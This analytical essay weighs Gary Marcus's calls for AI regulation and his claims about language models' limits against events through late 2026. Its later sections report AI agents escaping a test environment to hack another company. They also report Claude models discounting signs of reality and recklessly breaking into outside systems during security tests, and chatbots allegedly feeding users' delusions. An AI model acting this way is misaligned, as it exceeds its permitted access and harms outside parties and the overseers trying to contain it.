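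Hawley suggested that Congress instead pass a law letting anyone harmed by generative AI sue the company. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he said they could take a decade or more and that the law had gaps. It was unclear, for example, how copyright applied or what a court should do about a foreign actor who produces billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley asked whether he really thought litigation would be slower than Congress. "Yes, I do, in some ways," Marcus said. More than three years later, Marcus wrote that nothing substantial on AI had come to a vote, which suggests Hawley was right to doubt that Congress would act quickly.

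Hawley also asked about the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Marcus corrected his description, saying that the letter opposed only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, not AI research in general, and that it asked for more work on safety. He said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". The moratorium he cared about was on deployment, until companies had good safety cases, and he wasn't sure that OpenAI needed to stop work on its next model. When Senator Cory Booker said that nobody was going to pause, Marcus agreed. He had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems. Altman objected to a fixed-length pause because it was unclear what would happen after the six months. A moratorium on deployment would end when the company had shown that its product was safe enough, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as safe enough.

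### From the Senate to a boycott

At the hearing Marcus said that Altman's sincerity was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. He soon decided that Altman's sincerity didn't matter, and pointed out in an essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that Microsoft could reportedly do as it pleased with OpenAI's models, whatever Altman's worries. He wrote that nobody would leave the drug industry to regulate itself, and that AI should be treated the same way.

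In *Taming Silicon Valley*, published in September 2024, Marcus wrote that AI companies want citizens to absorb the damage from misinformation and voice-clone kidnapping scams "without them paying a nickel", as quoted in Hendrix (2024), *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*. Economists call such costs externalities, and a tax or a liability law can make the company pay them. IVN's *Gary Marcus on AI Regulation* (2024), which covers his conversation with the politician Andrew Yang, reports him saying that Congress had largely failed and that too many of its AI bills were self-serving.

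His demands grew in the late summer of 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. In an August 31 interview with Brangham and Norris, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he called the episode alarming but said such agents are "fundamentally not actually that smart". He thought telling them not to steal passwords doesn't work reliably because they don't understand the instruction. He put much of the blame on OpenAI for poor monitoring. He wanted binding best practices that change with the technology, as in finance, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

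A rule that takes effect at 100 million users would not have prevented this, because the agents were still being tested and had not reached any customers. In 2023 Marcus repeatedly told the senators that research could continue while the government limited deployment. The best practices he described on PBS, such as properly sealed test environments, also apply to research.

On September 9 he went further and called for a public boycott of generative AI. Marcus (2026) argued in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that companies should stop building "or at least deploying" AI that people cannot trust, and stop giving it access to the internet, until they can make it reliable. He answered the objection that China would carry on by saying it was time to make a deal with China. He wrote that he had been optimistic when he testified but had since lost faith in the government, and that a boycott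 was a last resort.

The essay relies partly on warnings from people inside the AI companies. Marcus quoted Evan Hubinger saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and cited a similar admission by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He acknowledged that some of this might be marketing and that they might be exaggerating the risks. He wrote that his own p(doom) was still low, but his "p(dystopia)" was high.

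Hubinger is in a good position to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and has no obvious commercial reason to say that it lacks one. He has no such advantage in estimating the odds of human extinction, so it is reasonable to believe him about the plan but not the odds. But the missing plan is for controlling machines much smarter than people, while Marcus insists in the same essay that the problem with today's machines is that they are "too unreliable", not too smart. The quotation supports Marcus's claim that companies are taking risks they cannot control, but it is little evidence of how dangerous an unreliable chatbot is.

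Marcus also wrote that developers may have to make determinism their central aim, because search engines and route planners are deterministic and have never unexpectedly hacked anyone. This confuses determinism with safety. A language model at a temperature of zero is nearly deterministic and can still give the same wrong answer every time. Route planners are safe mainly because they do only one thing.

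### Liability and regulation together

A week later he returned to his old argument with Hawley. Some investors and people close to the White House had begun to say that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, and that this made regulation unnecessary. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agreed that companies should be liable but argued that regulation was still necessary. He pointed out that commercial aviation has both, and would not be safe without rules on matters such as aircraft design. Hawley now supported both liability and regulation.

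A lawsuit compensates a victim after the harm, but only if the victim can show who caused it and the company has enough money to pay. The threat of a lawsuit may not deter a company at all from taking a small risk of catastrophe, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. Regulation can apply before anyone gets hurt. It also makes lawsuits easier, since a court can check whether the company followed the required practices instead of working out what a careful AI developer would have done. Marcus's 2023 proposals for disclosure and watermarking would also help victims sue by providing evidence.

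On September 29, President Trump announced an accord signed by AI industry leaders (PBS News, *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development*, 2026). That evening, Marcus said self-regulation was "not enough" for AI safety (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). He repeated the criticism on Fox Business on October 5. According to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026), he predicted there that AI would lead to deaths and called the White House's safety frameworks insufficient.

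### Which of his proposals are law?

Congress has not created the agency or the safety review that Marcus asked for. The steps in Trump's accord are voluntary, and *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) described Congress as inactive while states and cities considered their own rules. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. People can also sue AI companies under general laws, as Altman told Hawley, but they have no special federal right to do so.

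The European Union has adopted more of the list. Its AI Act, still a draft when Montgomery praised it to the senators, bans some uses and sets strict duties for others, though many of those duties do not apply yet. The Act also uses elements of the other two approaches for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and it lets the European Commission consider the number of users as well. Companies must publish a summary of their training data and mark AI-generated content, and those with the riskiest models must test them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these companies and order a recall. But the EU does not license chatbots, and a company can still release one to 100 million Europeans without first getting outside experts to approve a safety case.

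## Have his claims about limits and about harm held up?

Marcus told the senators that AI reasons poorly and that it would do serious harm. He could be right about one claim and wrong about the other. His claims about limits are easier to check, because for years he has published the questions that language models got wrong.

### The prompts that defeated GPT-2

In January 2020 Marcus tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by having it complete short passages. When a passage put two trophies on a table and then added a third, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus concluded that GPT-2's knowledge was superficial and that researchers should consider other approaches.

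The blogger Scott Alexander gave the same prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3 in 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counted five to seven right answers on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them. He then gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed when Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested it in 2020. In one of these, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had continued "You are now dead." The newer version had the person take a sip to see whether the grape juice had ruined the taste.

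Alexander also blamed some failures on the wording of the prompts. One prompt had someone leave their keys in a pub, go home, and say "My keys are now". GPT-3 completed the sentence by putting them in a purse, which is a reasonable way to continue a story. When Alexander asked directly where the keys were, it answered that they were still on the table in the bar.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the probability of a right answer had gone up between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought the newer models had only absorbed more data about how people string words together and still had no model of the world, so he and Davis could still break them easily. He also suspected that OpenAI might have added his published examples to its training data. Alexander had tried to rule this out by testing similar prompts of his own.

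Davis's better objection was that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, so he could not see whether the new one had got worse on others. If a model answers every question correctly half the time, at random, and someone re-asks six questions it failed, it will get about three right without having improved. A score of 4.5 out of 6 is therefore not much evidence of improvement. When Davis ran the full set, he found a much smaller improvement, and the new model did worse on some questions.

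Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. In his second reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported giving Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world model. He was close to 50-50 on whether scaling alone would be enough, and couldn't see how Marcus had ruled it out.

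Alexander was right about the prompts. GPT-4 answered them correctly, as Casey Newton later pointed out. But Marcus had a point that a model may get a familiar kind of question right because it was trained on a lot of similar text. A fairer test would use problems whose solutions the model is unlikely to have seen.

### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple tried to build such a test in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator. They tested reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer), including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

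In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

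| Puzzle | Shortest solution at size N | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 moves | 7 to 8 disks (127 to 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves | 4 checkers of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Depends on the boat as well | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Grows in proportion to N | Varied widely; for DeepSeek-R1, 4 blocks at temperature zero but 30 with random sampling |

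The models also wrote out less reasoning near the point of collapse, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that they only had to carry out the steps, made no meaningful difference.

Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. He also argued that models were cutting long answers short. Several did very well when he asked for a program that would print the solution to a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, though he ran only a few trials. Claude Opus wrote most of the rebuttal's text. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as "an error-ridden joke", since Lawsen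 had acknowledged that it began as a joke.

The criticism of River Crossing was still correct, and the Apple team removed the larger cases. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable case. Output length is a weaker explanation for the models' failures. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, solving Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. With eight disks, they typically made their first wrong move after about 40 moves.

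Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, a 2026 study of the same puzzles, includes a model of this kind. If the chance of a mistake is e on every move, the chance of completing L moves is

(1 − e)^L

A solver with a 1% chance of error on each move would finish without a mistake 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight, so a solver that understands the puzzle but slips occasionally would also seem to collapse. But Claude's actual drop was steeper. If it solved seven disks 75% of the time, it should have solved eight about 56% of the time at the same error rate, and it solved almost none. It also made a mistake within 50 moves with 12 disks, after getting through more than 100 moves with 10. The size of the puzzle seems to have made each move less reliable.

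A replication with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked for only a few moves at a time to avoid long answers, and the model still struggled at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where fewer sequences work. Difficulty therefore depended on more than the length of the solution.

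In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus presented the Apple results as confirming what he had argued since 1998, that neural networks generalize badly outside their training data. He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but said that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably. That is a good reason not to use a language model as a calculator, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason, since a person who slips on the 40th move may still understand the puzzle. Four puzzles also don't support his further conclusion that the chance of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI was "truly remote".

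In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called solving the puzzles with code "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI". He had recommended neurosymbolic systems for decades. They combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as logic or computer programs. He added that a model could have copied the program from the web. That is quite possible for the Tower of Hanoi.

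### Proofs nobody could copy

In 2026 AI solved many open problems, which had no existing solutions to copy. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) lists some of the most important. AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May and settled the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. OpenAI released hundreds more results in October. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers.

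Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The result means that computing the permanent, a certain function of a matrix, using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

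Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he argued that AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided Claude for months. He also gave much of the credit to Lean and to mathlib, Lean's library of over two million lines of human-written mathematics. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, as a feat of "brute force" that did not generalize to much else.

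He had said something similar about programming in April. He wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." Claude Code surrounds the language model with ordinary software, including a large set of if-then rules with 486 branch points.

He had made this argument in advance. In his 2022 reply to Alexander he wrote that language models were inherently weak "unless hybridized with symbolic systems", and in 2024 he predicted that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. Lean matters because a model that makes many mistakes can still produce a correct proof if a checker catches every one.

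But Lean mostly checks proofs, and a person or program still has to come up with them. If a proof has 100 steps and 20 plausible options at each, there are more than 10^130 possible sequences, far too many for Lean to check. Lean and a large part of mathlib had been available for years without anyone using them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The main addition was a language model good enough to suggest steps worth checking, directed by a talented mathematician.

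The same goes for Claude Code, which Anthropic first released in early 2025. *November Inflection*, a May 2026 essay on programming with AI, dates the turning point to November 2025, when better models came out, and particularly credits Opus 4.5 used with Claude Code. If the if-then rules had been the main cause, the jump should have come when the rules were introduced. GPT-2 attached to the same software would not have been a competent programmer.

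Deep Blue is also a poor comparison because it could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that writes software and answers questions about history. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who learned in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for weeks. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

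The charge of brute force rested partly on the proof's length, which Marcus gave as 250,000 pages. The day after his essay, Alpöge admitted that this figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages and reports that the organizations behind Lean and mathlib have full confidence in the proof. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

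People still struggle to learn anything from these proofs. OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem is 166 pages long, and one mathematician told NPR that it "is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). De Toffoli and Duede think a real proof should give people insight. Their complaint about what mathematics is for is serious, but an unreadable proof can still be the product of reasoning.

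Marcus was more open-minded about OpenAI's October results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) said the system might be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean, and complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. He was right to ask how often the system failed and whether it worked in rounds with the Lean checker, because the answers would help show how far the method could extend beyond mathematics.

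Marcus also defines "neurosymbolic" too broadly. In the April essay he counts any call to a piece of code as a use of symbolic AI. By that definition nearly every leading system in 2026 is a hybrid, so his claim about what language models cannot do "on their own" now has little bearing on the products people use. He deserves credit for recommending hybrids, but the proofs contradict his view that the neural part is only a mimic, since that part had to find arguments nobody had written.

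### What they still get wrong

Marcus's record is much better outside mathematics. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. That gap supports Marcus's old warning that good test scores can give an illusion of mastery. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, and falling short of a specialist research staff is a much less basic failure than miscounting trophies.

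Models also still make things up. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), a testing firm, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. That is a share of those questions, not of all its answers. At that rate, a model that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly would guess wrongly on about 24 of the rest and decline the other 16.

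*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, which reports the firm's October results, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4%. The measure leaves out how much a model knows, so a model that often declines to answer will do well on it. Still, such a large difference between language models means that developers can greatly reduce hallucination without replacing the technology. Marcus was right that scaling would not eliminate it, but he was mistaken if he meant that nothing else could reduce it.

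### Elections and persuasion

Marcus's most dramatic warning in 2023 was about elections, and it can be checked against those held in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, such as those where candidates had used AI to translate their speeches. For the deceptive half, they judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Meta said at the end of 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during major elections that year.

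A company has reason to play down misinformation on its own platforms, and both counts miss fakes that nobody noticed and don't measure the effect on votes. But Marcus had expected disinformation to decide elections, and there is no good evidence that AI fakes decided a major one in 2024. Models were fluent enough to write the lies, but propagandists already had cheap ways of making things up, and they still had to get people to see and believe what they made.

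The evidence on persuasion in conversation is different. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured how far participants' views moved and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

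The models' competence and weakness both contributed to this result. A model has to be good at finding relevant arguments to change anyone's mind, but one that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of true ones. This evidence is much stronger support for Marcus's warning to the senators about chatbots that shape opinions than the experiment he cited in 2023. It doesn't show how much chatbots would change opinions outside a study, where most people don't argue about politics with a machine.

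### Lawsuits and break-ins

Marcus warned in 2023 about medical misinformation and suicide, and lawsuits now allege similar harms. Eight American states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has ruled on these allegations.

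If the states can prove the allegations in their suits, Marcus will have been right about the kinds of harm, though the suits will not show how common those harms are or how many people ChatGPT has helped. Bad medical advice would clearly be a result of the chatbot's limits. A chatbot that feeds someone's delusions for weeks has to misjudge what the person needs, but it also has to be engaging enough to hold their attention, and the clumsy chatbots of the past would have had trouble doing that for so long.

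The break-ins of 2026 show competence more clearly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly with their tasks. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

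Marcus identified the right kind of danger three years early in his warning about Auto-GPT. He had expected such bots to leave security holes in their own code. Instead, models skilled enough to find holes in other people's systems exploited them without good judgment about where they were operating. This poor judgment caused damage only because the models were good at hacking and people had given them a connection they weren't supposed to have. His phrase "mediocre AI" fits the models' judgment but not their hacking.

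He can also be too quick to suspect unreliable AI. After a large Microsoft outage in November, Marcus wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that "nobody will be surprised" if code written by generative AI turned out to be the cause. Microsoft said the outage did not stem from AI, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026). The Associated Press did find an indirect link between AI and some of that month's other failures. Organizations were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and such fixes can cause outages. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency.
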